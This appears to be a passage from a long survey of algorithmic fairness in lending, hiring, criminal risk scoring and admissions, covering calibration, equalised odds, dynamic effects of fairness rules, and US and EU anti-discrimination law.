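*People Are Not Coins*, according to a summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, accepts that many fairness criteria are not necessary for every automated system, but argues that Hedden's case does not apply to most systems in use today and that some of these may have to satisfy the criteria. One difference is that a coin's label gives that coin's own chance of heads, while a lender has to infer an applicant's risk from how other people behaved. A reliable applicant may then be treated as risky because people who resemble her defaulted. She could reasonably complain about this, but she would have the same complaint whatever her group, and equalising error rates between groups would not necessarily help her.

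### Whether calibration does better

Hedden's case rules out every criterion except calibration, which Hedden considers a plausible requirement of fairness. If a score of 0.7 meant a 70% chance of repayment in one group and 50% in another, a lender would have to interpret the same score differently depending on the applicant's group.

Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, doubts that fairness is a matter of calibration alone. He argues that we do not usually think a lack of calibration makes a hiring process unfairly biased, and that it is hard to see why algorithms should be different.

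Hu objects that everyone belongs to many groups. A score can be calibrated for Black and White people but not for men and women, and only a perfect predictor is calibrated for every group a person belongs to. COMPAS scores, for example, were roughly calibrated by race, but ProPublica estimated that 61.2% of men with a high-risk rating reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5% of women. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, which Broward County did not use. A judge who took a woman's high score at face value would therefore overestimate her risk.

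Hedden could reply that calibration matters only for groups such as races and sexes, whose members face discrimination. But this would weaken his argument from the coin case, which assumes that fairness requires the same things for arbitrary rooms of people as for races and sexes. The reply would also fail to address combinations of groups, such as Black women, for whom a score may be misleading even if it is calibrated by race and by sex separately.

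### Attempts to reconcile the criteria

Reich and Vijaykumar (2021), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, avoid the conflict by requiring the score to be calibrated and the decisions based on it to have equal error rates. The impossibility results do not rule this out, because they apply only when a single score or a single set of decisions has to meet both requirements.

The original two groups of 100, in which equalised odds held, show how this works. Give each applicant a score equal to the success rate among people in the same group who received the same decision:

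| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Score of those selected | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Score of those rejected | 0.20 | 0.06 |

These scores are calibrated by construction. If the lender approves everyone with a score of at least 0.4, whatever their group, it selects the same people as before. Its decisions then combine calibrated scores, a single cut-off and equal error rates.

Whether the solution works depends on the lender's costs. It works at a cut-off of 0.4, but a lender whose losses on bad loans call for a cut-off of 0.86 would reject everyone. Reich and Vijaykumar give a test for whether a solution exists at a particular cut-off, and show that more informative data make one easier to find. They report that their method eliminated the gaps in COMPAS's error rates while keeping its scores calibrated. In a study of loan applicants with different levels of education, the method produced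 more profit than leaving out sensitive features, and creditworthy applicants were more likely to receive loans.

Predictive parity still fails, which Reich and Vijaykumar acknowledge is unavoidable. The method may also have to hide information from the lender. Some of the 32 people with a score of 0.50 might have only a 30% chance of repaying. A lender that knew this would reject them, and the error rates would no longer be equal. The method searches for the most accurate score that meets both conditions, so it hides no more than necessary. But a lender that values formal equal opportunity could object to hiding any relevant qualification.

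Another approach weakens one of the criteria. *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (Nielsen and Stewart 2024) proposes a condition called Spanning, which every calibrated score satisfies and which can hold together with equalised odds even when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect. Replacing calibration with Spanning removes the contradiction. To remove the moral conflict as well, supporters of this approach would have to show that people who want calibration lose nothing important by accepting the weaker condition.

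Fabian Beigang would keep the criteria but change who is compared. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his proposal is to pair people from the two groups who differ only in group membership, then check predictive parity and equalised odds within this matched sample. Suppose an auditor matches each of the second group's 100 applicants with someone from a larger first group who has the same income, debts and repayment history. If 20 people from each group in the matched sample would succeed, the base rates are equal, and a model can meet both criteria without predicting perfectly.

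The matched test captures formal equal opportunity well because it compares people with the same qualifications. It cannot detect the injustice described by the third and fourth views, because matching removes the differences in income and schooling that unequal chances produce. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection to causal models also applies to matching. If traits such as income are part of what race is, nobody can match people on everything except race.

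ProPublica also used a statistical model to compare similar defendants. After adjusting for age, sex, past crimes and later arrests, it found that Black defendants were still 45% more likely than White defendants to receive a higher-risk score. But it did not adjust for other items on the COMPAS questionnaire, such as housing and employment. Doing so might have narrowed the gap, but whether an auditor should adjust for housing, for example, depends on whether it is a legitimate reason to treat a defendant as dangerous.

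## What fair rules do to people's prospects over time

The criteria compared so far evaluate a rule by the decisions it produces on one occasion. Supporters of the fourth view object that a lender or employer can meet all of these criteria and leave people's lives as unequal as before. Part of this dispute is empirical, because today's decisions affect the qualifications that later decision-makers see. *A broader view of discrimination* gives the example of employers who notice a correlation between chess skill and productivity among software engineers and start hiring chess players. Even if chess does not improve programming, chess players will then get better jobs and learn more in them, so the employers' rule will keep looking accurate.

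### How a loan changes a credit score

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, a different team from the one behind RAWLSNET, modelled this process for a lender and two groups of borrowers. Each person has a credit score x and a chance ρ(x) of repaying. Repayment raises the score by g points and default lowers it by l points, so the average effect of a loan on the borrower's score is:

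Δ(x) = g × ρ(x) − l × (1 − ρ(x))

In the simulation, repaying a loan raises a borrower's score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150, so a loan raises a person's expected score only if her chance of repaying is above two in three. A lender that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan requires a chance of at least 80%. It therefore refuses people whose chances fall between these thresholds, even though a loan would raise their scores on average. A fairness criterion can help them by making the lender approve more people.

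A fair rule can also lead a lender to approve too many people. Suppose that, in a group of 100 people, 20 have a 90% chance of repaying, 20 have a 75% chance and 60 have a 50% chance. The lender approves the safest borrowers first, and refusal leaves a person's score unchanged.

| Loans to the group | Average change in score across all 100 people |
|---|---|
| 20 (most profitable for the lender) | +10.5 |
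| 40 | +14.25 |
| 50 | +10.5 |
| 78 | 0 |
| 100 | −8.25 |

A criterion that raises the number of loans from the 20 that profit-seeking would produce to anything below 50 increases the group's average score more than profit-seeking would. Between 50 and 78 loans, the average score still rises, but by less than it would with no criterion. Above 78, it falls.

### When a criterion helps and when it harms

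Liu and colleagues prove that demographic parity and true positive parity can each lead to improvement, stagnation or decline, depending on the two groups' scores and sizes. Demographic parity is most dangerous when the disadvantaged group is small and the other group's approval rate is far higher. A lender required to equalise approval rates will choose the cheapest way to do it, and lending too freely to a few people costs less than turning away many good borrowers in the larger group.

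True positive parity often leads to more cautious lending. Suppose two groups' scores have the same spread, but one group scores lower throughout, and the chance of repaying rises steadily with the score. The lower-scoring group's repayers are then more concentrated among its top scorers, so the lender can reach a given share of them with fewer loans.

In other cases, true positive parity gives a disadvantaged group fewer loans than it would get with no fairness criterion. Suppose 40 of its 100 members have a 95% chance of repaying and the other 60 have a 5% chance. In an advantaged group of the same size, 60 people have a 90% chance and 40 have a 70% chance. A lender that requires at least an 80% chance of repayment approves 40 people from the disadvantaged group and 60 from the advantaged one. These loans reach 93% of the people who would repay in the disadvantaged group but only 66% in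 the advantaged group. The cheapest way for the lender to equalise these rates is to cut the disadvantaged group's loans from 40 to about 28.

In the model, a lender that seeks only profit never lowers a group's average score. This theorem assumes that every loan the lender expects to profit from also raises the borrower's expected score. The assumption is reasonable where a default costs the lender the whole sum and repayment earns it only interest. It could fail for a lender that makes its money from late fees.

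The other results also depend on simplifications. The model covers a single round of lending, assumes the score captures everything relevant to repayment, and tracks group averages, which can rise even when lending ruins some borrowers. Liu and colleagues also relax the assumption that the lender reads everyone's score correctly. If the lender underestimates the disadvantaged group's scores, it lends that group too little, and both criteria help in more cases.

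### Simulations with real credit scores

Liu and colleagues then applied the model to the Black and White borrowers in the 2003 credit-score data that Hardt and colleagues had used. When a default cost the lender four times what a repaid loan earned, demographic parity lowered the Black group's average score, but true positive parity and profit-seeking did not. When a default cost ten times as much, the lender was more careful and none of the three rules lowered the average. The scores and default rates are real, but the 75-point gain for repaying and the 150-point loss for defaulting are assumptions, and nobody tracked what happened to actual borrowers.

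*Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making* (2019) simulated lending over a longer period with almost the same data. True positive parity left both groups better off. Demographic parity eventually did too, but it temporarily harmed the *advantaged* group. The two simulations start from the same scores but differ in which group demographic parity harms, which suggests that the answer depends heavily on how the modellers assume scores change.

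Lenders may also gain from fairer rules. An applicant exactly at the lender's cut-off brings it neither profit nor loss on average, so lowering the cut-off slightly costs almost nothing today. If the loan makes her a more profitable customer than a refusal would, the lender gains when she returns. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* that, under this condition, any rule that gives too little weight to protecting the worse-off group is worse than some fairer rule once the effects on later applicants are counted. If fairness instead means equalising the groups, the lender's gains from one group must also exceed its losses from the other, because it may refuse more people from the advantaged group. In simulations with the credit-score data, rules with a small weight on fairness also did worse than fairer ones, provided that refusals cost the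 lender nothing.

Valdrighi and colleagues show that a lender judged by its accuracy can do better when applicants become less likely to repay, because it can then correctly refuse them.

Liu and colleagues suggest dropping the comparison between groups and choosing the number of loans that most improves the disadvantaged group's scores, within a limit on lost profit. In the example above, that would be 40 loans if the lender could afford them. This is a sensible way to raise people's welfare, but it does not operationalise equal opportunity, because it does not require that people with equal claims have equal chances.

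### Opportunities passed between generations

Heidari and Kleinberg (2021), in *Allocating Opportunities in a Dynamic Model of Intergenerational Mobility*, ask what a planner would do who cared about many generations but not at all about equality. In each generation, society can offer an opportunity such as college to a fixed share of people, α. Everyone has an ability, a, which is spread evenly between 0 and 1 in rich and poor families alike. The chance of succeeding at college is:

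σa for a disadvantaged person, and σa + τ for an advantaged person

σ is how much ability matters, and τ is the head start from a better-off family. A disadvantaged person who succeeds becomes advantaged and passes this status on to her descendants. The planner aims to maximise successes over all generations, giving each generation γ times the weight of the one before, where γ is less than 1.

A planner considering only one generation would choose the people most likely to succeed. Over several generations, a disadvantaged person's success has extra value, because it gives later generations more candidates with a head start. Suppose σ is 0.6, τ is 0.4, γ is 0.9 and college has room for 20% of people. When 42% of the population is disadvantaged, moving one more person into the advantaged group produces about 0.32 extra successes later, after discounting. The most able disadvantaged candidate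 has a 60% chance of success, so admitting her is worth 0.60 + 0.60 × 0.32, or about 0.79. The planner would be indifferent between her and an advantaged candidate with a 79% chance of success.

Heidari and Kleinberg prove that there is a tipping point of this kind. The planner sets a lower bar for disadvantaged candidates, in terms of their chance of success, as long as their share of the population is above:

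φ* = 1 − (ασ / 2τ) × (1 + √(1 + 2τγ / (1 − γ)))

If the formula gives a number below 0 or above 1 − α, the tipping point is 0 or 1 − α instead. In the example, the result depends greatly on the planner's patience:

| Weight on each generation relative to the one before (γ) | Share of disadvantaged people at which the planner stops favouring them |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 65% |
| 0.9 | 42% |
| 0.98 | 0% |

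Only the most patient of these planners continues until nobody is disadvantaged. Discounting the future by 3% a year gives a γ of about 0.48 over a 25-year generation, so such patience would be unusual. It is not needed when there are many places and the head start is small. If college had room for half the population, with τ at 0.2 and σ at 0.8, a planner with any concern for future generations would continue until nobody is disadvantaged.

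At the tipping point, the planner applies the same high threshold to everyone, and no disadvantaged candidate can meet it. In the example with γ at 0.9, 42% of the population would then get no college places. Efficiency alone can therefore stop justifying help for disadvantaged people while many of them still need it.

Even before that, the planner's policy falls short of Rawls's principle, which would require the same minimum ability in both groups. Heidari and Kleinberg point out that the policy never favours a disadvantaged person over a more able advantaged one. At the tipping point of 42%, an advantaged candidate needs an ability of about 0.66 to get a place, while a disadvantaged candidate needs 1.

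The theorem assumes that the planner can observe everyone's ability exactly, that society never changes in other respects, and that college is the only opportunity to allocate. It also assumes that advantaged families are no more likely to fall in status by chance than disadvantaged families are to rise. Heidari and Kleinberg could study the opposite case only by computer. In that case, the planner had to keep favouring disadvantaged people indefinitely to stop the population from sliding back. It favoured them most when they were a moderately sized group, because lifting a very large group would have sacrificed too many immediate successes. This case may be more realistic for some families. Heidari and Kleinberg cite evidence that well-off Black Americans are more likely than well-off White Americans to fall in status, although their model covers class, not race.

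### Blindness in practice

Researchers have observed the effects of a real fairness rule, one that hides a sensitive fact from decision-makers, in a large field experiment. "Ban the box" laws initially hide applicants' criminal records from employers. Supporters hoped the laws would reduce unemployment among Black men, who are more likely to have a record. In *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, Agan and Starr (2018) sent about 15,000 online applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after the laws took effect. They randomly assigned each applicant a name typical of Black or White men, and either a criminal record or none.

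Before ban-the-box laws, employers who asked about criminal records called back 8.2% of applications with a record and 13.4% of those without, according to J-PAL's *Examining Employer Race-based Discrimination Before and After Ban the Box*, a summary from a network that promotes randomised trials. The racial gap was much smaller, at about 0.8 percentage points. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Economics* reports that White applicants received 7% more callbacks than Black applicants before the laws and 45% more afterwards.

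Agan and Starr call it statistical discrimination when employers guess from race who has a criminal record, but these employers used statistics poorly. J-PAL notes that having a GED, an alternative to a high school diploma, predicts a record much better than race does, yet employers treated applicants with GEDs and diplomas alike. The experiment shows how people respond to missing information. A model might use different substitutes, and one trained on accurate data would probably have used the GED. The experiment still refutes the idea that hiding a fact that counts against a group will reliably help that group.

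Callbacks are only one step towards a job, and studies of employment have mixed results. The Washington Examiner's *Study* reports that the economist Jennifer Doleac found lower employment among Black and Hispanic men without college degrees after ban-the-box laws took effect, while the researchers Shoag and Veuger found gains for low-skilled African American workers and probable losses for women. Collateral Consequences Resource Center's *Do ban-the-box policies increase racial discrimination in hiring?* concludes from the early research that the laws help people with criminal records, and adds that the National Employment Law Project has published a critique of the studies that found harm.

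Someone who cares mainly about second chances could thus support ban-the-box laws despite their effect on racial gaps. In the research brief *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Statistical Discrimination*, Agan and Starr judge the laws counterproductive on their own as a way to reduce racial disparity. They suggest combining them with stronger enforcement against racial discrimination or with tax credits for hiring people with records.

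### Many employers, one vendor

People's prospects also depend on how separate decisions combine. Earlier writers on bottlenecks feared that employers who buy the same software would all reject the same applicants. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) tests this with four years of records from pymetrics, a vendor that scores applicants by how they play online games. The data cover 3.4 million applicants and 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The vendor's models recommended against 41.8% of applications on average, and employers usually reject such applicants without human review.

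| Positions applied for | Applicants rejected for all of them | Share expected if each position independently rejected 41.8% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10% | 3% |
| 10 | 4% | 0.02% |

The last column is a rough guide because positions differ in how many people they reject. Bommasani and colleagues' more exact baseline also fell well below the observed rates. One reason for the overlap is that pymetrics stored a person's game results for 330 days and reused them, so a single bad performance could affect later applications. Also, 42 models served more than one employer. Few people applied to two employers with the same model, but those who did received the same score twice.

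For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which other researchers had sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American firms. The number of applicants rejected everywhere was about what would be expected if the firms had decided independently. They take this as a sign that the excess may come from centralised screening.

The comparison is weaker than it looks because the fictitious applicants in that experiment were designed to be equally appealing, while real applicants differ in ability. If ten employers independently looked for the same real skills, they would also tend to reject the same people. We therefore cannot tell from these data how much of the observed excess over chance the shared vendor caused. The study also did not test whether the games predict job performance, which would help show whether the exclusions had a legitimate reason.

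Bommasani and colleagues also simulated whether applying more widely would have helped, by running 939 applicants through 495 of the vendor's real models. Every applicant received a recommendation from at least 52 models. But if people applied only to positions that shared applicants with their earlier choices, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions had been independent.

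The same records show how pooling decisions can hide unequal treatment. Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, which passes the 80 percent rule. When each position was tested separately, however, 10.6% of positions failed the rule for Black applicants by a statistically significant margin, and those positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. About 60% of applicants did not state their race, so the extent of the unequal treatment is uncertain.

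All this concerns game-based tests from one vendor. Employers who share a language model might reject more or fewer of the same people, depending on how much their instructions to it differ.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether shared rankings shut more people out of work. Suppose three firms with one vacancy each rank five candidates identically. The firms hire the top three candidates in turn, leaving two without work. Two would also be left without work if the firms ranked the candidates differently. The shared ranking affects only which people miss out, and this is most worrying if they tend to belong to the same race or sex.

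The argument works where firms go down the list until they fill their vacancies. It works less well with a fixed cut-off like the one in the pymetrics data, because a person below it stays there however many higher-scoring candidates have found jobs elsewhere. An evaluator would therefore need to know how employers use a shared score as well as how many of them use it.

### People who never apply

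Bommasani and colleagues mention that repeated rejection may lead some people to stop looking for work. If so, unfair decisions can reduce the number of later applicants. The usual criteria don't detect this loss when a random half of a group stays away. In the earlier example with two groups of 100, the first group shows how large the loss can be.

| | Everyone applies | A random half applies |
|---|---|---|
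| Applicants | 100 | 50 |
| Approved, and would repay | 40 | 20 |
| Approved, but would default | 10 | 5 |
| Share of applicants approved | 50% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% |
| Share of approved borrowers who repay | 80% | 80% |

The rates stay the same, but the group receives half as many loans. With the score changes Liu and colleagues assumed, the average gain across all 100 people would fall from 15 points to 7.5.

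This arithmetic holds only if the lender keeps the same rule and the people who stay away are a random sample. If the strongest candidates give up first, the rates will change. The lender might also adjust its thresholds, because a smaller group has less influence on the most profitable way to satisfy a parity condition.

Uber's records show that a participation gap can be much larger than the pay gap people usually measure. *A broader view of discrimination* reports that male and female drivers differ by 7% in hourly pay but by a factor of 2.7 in participation. Comparing only the drivers who remain cannot show whether discrimination drove some women away.

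An evaluator can fix the criteria by replacing the share of applicants approved with an estimate of the share of all *eligible* people who get a loan, which falls from 50% to 25% in the example. A lender's files do not contain this number, so she would need a survey or census of the people the lender could have served. She would still have to find out why some of them did not apply.

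## Whether group-conscious rules are lawful, and who should pay

Someone who finds that a rule holds a group back still has to choose a remedy. Many proposed remedies use group membership to set a threshold, adjust a score or train a model. In the United States, using group membership in these ways may itself be illegal discrimination.

### Two kinds of discrimination

American law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. *Disparate treatment* means treating people differently because of a trait such as race or sex. *Disparate impact* means using a neutral practice that disproportionately excludes one group without adequate justification. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in 1971, in a case against the Duke Power Company, which required a high school education or a passing score on an intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to job performance, and both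 disproportionately excluded Black workers. Lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Court ruled that this did not excuse the practice.

In 1991 Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII, the main federal law on employment discrimination. Justice Department lawyers set out the resulting test in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026):

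1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that it refused an equally effective alternative with less impact.

A hiring model that recommends fewer women than men can be lawful if it predicts job performance, unless the employer turned down an equally good model with a smaller gap.

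### Where the proposals meet trouble

| Proposal | Where group membership enters | Risk of a disparate-treatment claim |
|---|---|---|
| Separate thresholds, bonus points or ranks by race or sex | The decision | High |
| Adjusting each applicant's score with a causal model of race | The decision | High |
| Imposing a parity condition in training, then hiding group membership | Training only | Unsettled |
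| Ranking applicants within schools, or by school poverty | Nowhere, though the designers may have race in mind | Lower, but now before the Supreme Court |
| Comparing groups' selection rates | Measurement only | Low |

The US Civil Rights Act of 1991 bans adjusting employment test scores or using different cut-offs by race or sex. An employer that used Hardt and colleagues' group-specific thresholds on such a test would break this law. Members of majority groups can also sue for discrimination, and in 2025 the Supreme Court ruled that they face no extra burden of proof.

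Using group data only in training is harder to classify. The finished model gives two applicants with the same features the same score, whatever their race, but the engineers chose its weights partly to change how groups fare. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that even neutral actions are intentional discrimination if their purpose is to alter racial balance. The Supreme Court's 2009 decision about firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, is less restrictive. The Court ruled against the city for throwing out the results of a promotion exam because White candidates had outperformed others. But it also said that employers may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. Engineers who choose between models before anyone applies are closer to designing a test than to discarding its results.

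### What the 2023 ruling changed

Until 2023, American colleges could treat an applicant's race as one factor among many. That year, the Supreme Court ruled against the admissions programmes at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. It found their goals, such as training future leaders, too vague for a court to measure, and categories such as "Asian" and "Hispanic" too broad. It also objected that the programmes had no logical end point. People who favour correcting for past disadvantage face similar questions about whom to compare and how much to correct.

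The Court still allowed colleges to consider what an applicant writes about how race has affected her life, provided that they judge her as an individual. A college may give credit to a student who describes overcoming discrimination, but it may not add 150 points to her score because her racial group averages 150 points less. The ruling excludes the group-level version of the third view, which is the easiest to compute, and leaves a version that depends on reading individual applications.

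Colleges can also use race-neutral substitutes such as school or region, but these may be less effective. Keswani and Celis, in *Algorithmic Fairness From the Perspective of Legal Anti-discrimination Principles*, cite research finding that degree attainment and later wages fell among underrepresented minorities after California replaced race-based admissions preferences with places for top students from each area.

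Neutral substitutes also face legal challenge. In October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear a case about selective middle schools in Montgomery County, Maryland (Balingit, 2026, *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions*). Pupils need a qualifying test score to enter a lottery, and the score is higher for those from richer schools. This is close to John Roemer's ranking within types, with school poverty as the circumstance. A group of parents says the district designed its policy to admit more Black and Latino pupils at the expense of Asian Americans.

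The lower courts dismissed the case because Asian American pupils were still not underrepresented compared with the applicant pool. The result depends on whether a group's share of places is compared with its share of applicants or with its previous share of places. Suppose a group makes up 30% of applicants and its share of places falls from 45% to 35%. It is still overrepresented, but it has lost more than a fifth of its previous share. The justices will decide whether a group must show disproportionate harm to prove that a neutral policy intentionally discriminates against it.

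### The 2025 executive order

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (Federal Register, 2025), an order that made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. He told agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority and asked the Attorney General to consider whether federal law overrides state laws that impose similar liability.

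The order's stated ideal is "equality of opportunity, not equal outcomes", in which people are judged as individuals and on merit. This is formal equal opportunity, with particular emphasis on ignoring race and sex. It does not require that children from different classes have equal prospects, as Rawls's principle would. One clause calls for guidance on giving people access to jobs whether or not they have been to college, which resembles Joseph Fishkin's proposals for loosening bottlenecks.

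Unlike the order, formal equal opportunity requires selection on relevant qualifications, whatever the selector's motives. Duke Power's requirements violated this doctrine even if nobody at the company meant to exclude Black workers, and a disparate-impact claim was the means of enforcing it. A supporter of formal equal opportunity could therefore oppose the order, or support it because they think the law had come to penalise relevant requirements as well.

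Agencies have since acted on the order:

- In December 2025 the Justice Department published a rule removing disparate-impact provisions from its regulations on recipients of federal funds.
- In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, were unconstitutional. In its view, employers need only show that a practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid business purpose, and tests and background checks are presumptively related to the job.
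- Later that month the EEOC rescinded two documents nearly 40 years old, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026).
- By August the Federal Trade Commission had also given up disparate-impact cases, as Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports.
- In October the EEOC voted to withdraw its 2012 guidance on applicants with criminal records, according to Colvin (2026), in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*.

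The EEOC has also sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Law360's *EEOC Takes Key Step Toward Scrapping Workforce Data Reports* describes another proposal to stop requiring employers to report workforce demographics, which would leave outsiders with less data for comparing groups under any doctrine.

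None of this repeals the statute. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that workers can still bring private and state-law claims. Massachusetts reached its settlement with the student lender Earnest three months after Trump signed the order. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that employers are unsure whether to keep testing their hiring tools for disparate impact.

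### The case for the order and the case against it

Defenders of the order argue that disparate-impact liability causes the discrimination it is meant to prevent. Nearly every job requirement excludes more of one group than another, so an employer that fears a lawsuit has a reason to adjust its hiring by race. New Haven did something similar when it discarded its exam. The Office of Legal Counsel adds that proving a test's value is very burdensome, since the guidelines list 34 "essential" items of documentation for one kind of study alone. When employers use racial preferences, they disadvantage members of other groups. Barone (2025), in *Trump's Push for Equal Rights and Against Quotas*, calls the order a major advance for equal rights under law.

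Critics reply that the doctrine removes arbitrary barriers and does not require racial proportions. An employer can defend a job-related test, however unequal the results. The law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson, in an abstract on Legal Theory Blog (*Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact*, 2026), point out that Congress put the doctrine in the statute, and say the Office of Legal Counsel offers no evidence that the doctrine forces employers to discriminate. Stacey Young, a former Justice Department civil rights attorney quoted in JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC 'disparate impact' policies* (2026), warns that discrimination does not always come from explicit hostility, so requiring proof of intent would leave more of it unchecked. Her warning is relevant to models because they can learn an irrelevant proxy without anyone intending it.

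Part of the disagreement is about facts, such as how often employers balance their hiring by race to avoid lawsuits, and how many irrelevant requirements they would keep if the lawsuits stopped. The rest is about the purpose of discrimination law. Keswani and Celis distinguish *anti-classification*, the principle that decision-makers should disregard protected traits, from *anti-subordination*, the principle that they should dismantle social hierarchies, using those traits if necessary. They argue that most fairness methods in machine learning follow anti-classification. This is doubtful for methods that equalise results across racial groups by setting a different threshold for each, since these methods use a person's race to choose the threshold.

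### European law

Under EU law, *indirect discrimination* occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to pursue a legitimate aim. Claimants do not have to prove intent. EU law also permits *positive action*, measures to prevent or compensate for disadvantages linked to traits such as race or sex.

The EU's Court of Justice has limited the preferences employers can give women. In 1995 it rejected an automatic preference for equally qualified women. In 1997 it accepted a preference that left room for each candidate's circumstances. In 2000 it rejected a Swedish rule that could put a less qualified woman ahead of a better qualified man. An employer that used group thresholds to hire lower-scoring applicants could therefore also be breaking EU law.

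Europe has gone further in allowing providers of AI systems to look for bias. Under the AI Act of 2024, providers of high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, lending and education, may in exceptional cases use sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if other data, such as synthetic data, would not be enough, and they must delete the sensitive data afterwards. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending this permission to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them. Permission to use the data does not settle whether a particular correction is lawful.

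The legal scholar Sandra Wachter, with Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell, has asked which fairness metrics suit EU law. They call a metric *bias preserving* if a model that perfectly reproduced the labels would always satisfy it, and *bias transforming* if such a model might fail it. Equalised odds and true positive parity are bias preserving, while demographic parity is bias transforming. In the earlier example of two groups of 100, a perfect predictor would satisfy equalised odds but fail demographic parity, because it would select 50 people from one group and 20 from the other.

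Wachter and colleagues argue that EU law aims at substantive equality, so anyone who relies on a bias-preserving metric may have to justify the inequality that remains. They favour bias-transforming metrics, especially one that compares selection rates among people who are alike in the respects that can legitimately affect selection. Their distinction helps identify metrics that treat the labels as given, but it does not show whether the labels are unjust. Labels can differ between groups for good reason, since doctors should treat more members of a group in which a disease is more common. EU law also allows employers to justify a disadvantage, and it permits positive action more often than it requires it.

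### Who bears the cost

In *Relative notions of fairness*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan say that who bears the cost of helping disadvantaged groups depends on which view of equal opportunity one holds. The narrow view requires only that similarly qualified people be treated similarly. Nobody pays under this view, because better criteria and data also serve the decision-maker's legitimate goals. Under the middle view, the decision-maker pays to correct for past disadvantage and may pass the cost on to applicants. Under the broad view, taxpayers pay for fairer institutions.

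Even under the narrow view, someone may have to pay, because gathering better data about a small group may cost a lender more than it earns from the extra loans. In Hardt and colleagues' credit-score study, true positive parity cost the lender about 7% of its maximum profit.

On the middle view, an institution may never recover what it spends, as when an employer trains a promising recruit who then leaves for a rival. *Relative notions of fairness* accepts this and holds that some institutions should pay anyway. But a lender that bears such costs alone may lose business to competitors, which is a reason to require all lenders to bear them or to subsidise them from taxes.

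Rejected applicants can bear the burden too. In the earlier admissions example, if the college replaced the single cut-off with equal admission rates, ten in every 100 applicants from the first group would lose their places, although they did nothing to cause the inequality. The college could avoid this by admitting the second group at the first group's original rate, but it would need two-thirds more places. If the government funded those places, the cost would move to taxpayers, as on the broad view.

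### Making one group worse off

Strict parity can also make some people worse off without helping anyone, which philosophers call *levelling down*. In 1971 the Supreme Court upheld Jackson, Mississippi's decision to close its public swimming pools instead of desegregating them. The closure left Black and White residents equally without access to the pools.

Machine learning can produce similar results. RAWLSNET, for example, equalised men's and women's promotion chances by lowering both. Dominik Zietlow and colleagues found in 2022 that existing fairness methods for image classifiers narrowed the gaps between groups by reducing accuracy for every group, and most of all for the groups where accuracy had been highest.

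The usual reply is the *max-min* rule, which is to make the lowest result as high as possible. Heidari and colleagues applied it to group averages. If a screening test detects 80% of cancers in one group and 60% in another, following the rule means making the lower rate as high as possible.

| Option | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the current test | 80% | 60% |
| Make the test worse for the first group | 60% | 60% |
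| Collect more data on the second group | 78% | 68% |

Strict parity selects the second option, although that option misses more cancers and helps nobody. The max-min rule selects the third. If more data were unavailable, the max-min rule would rank the first two options equally, because the lowest rate is 60% in both. It would then need a tie-breaker, such as comparing the better-off group next, to reject levelling down.

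The max-min rule also permits any gap that cannot be narrowed without lowering the worst result, which may be too permissive if the gap comes from prejudice. It is less useful when applicants compete for a fixed number of places. The lowest group selection rate is then highest when all groups have the same rate, so applying max-min to selection rates requires demographic parity. Some applicants would still lose places to others with lower scores.
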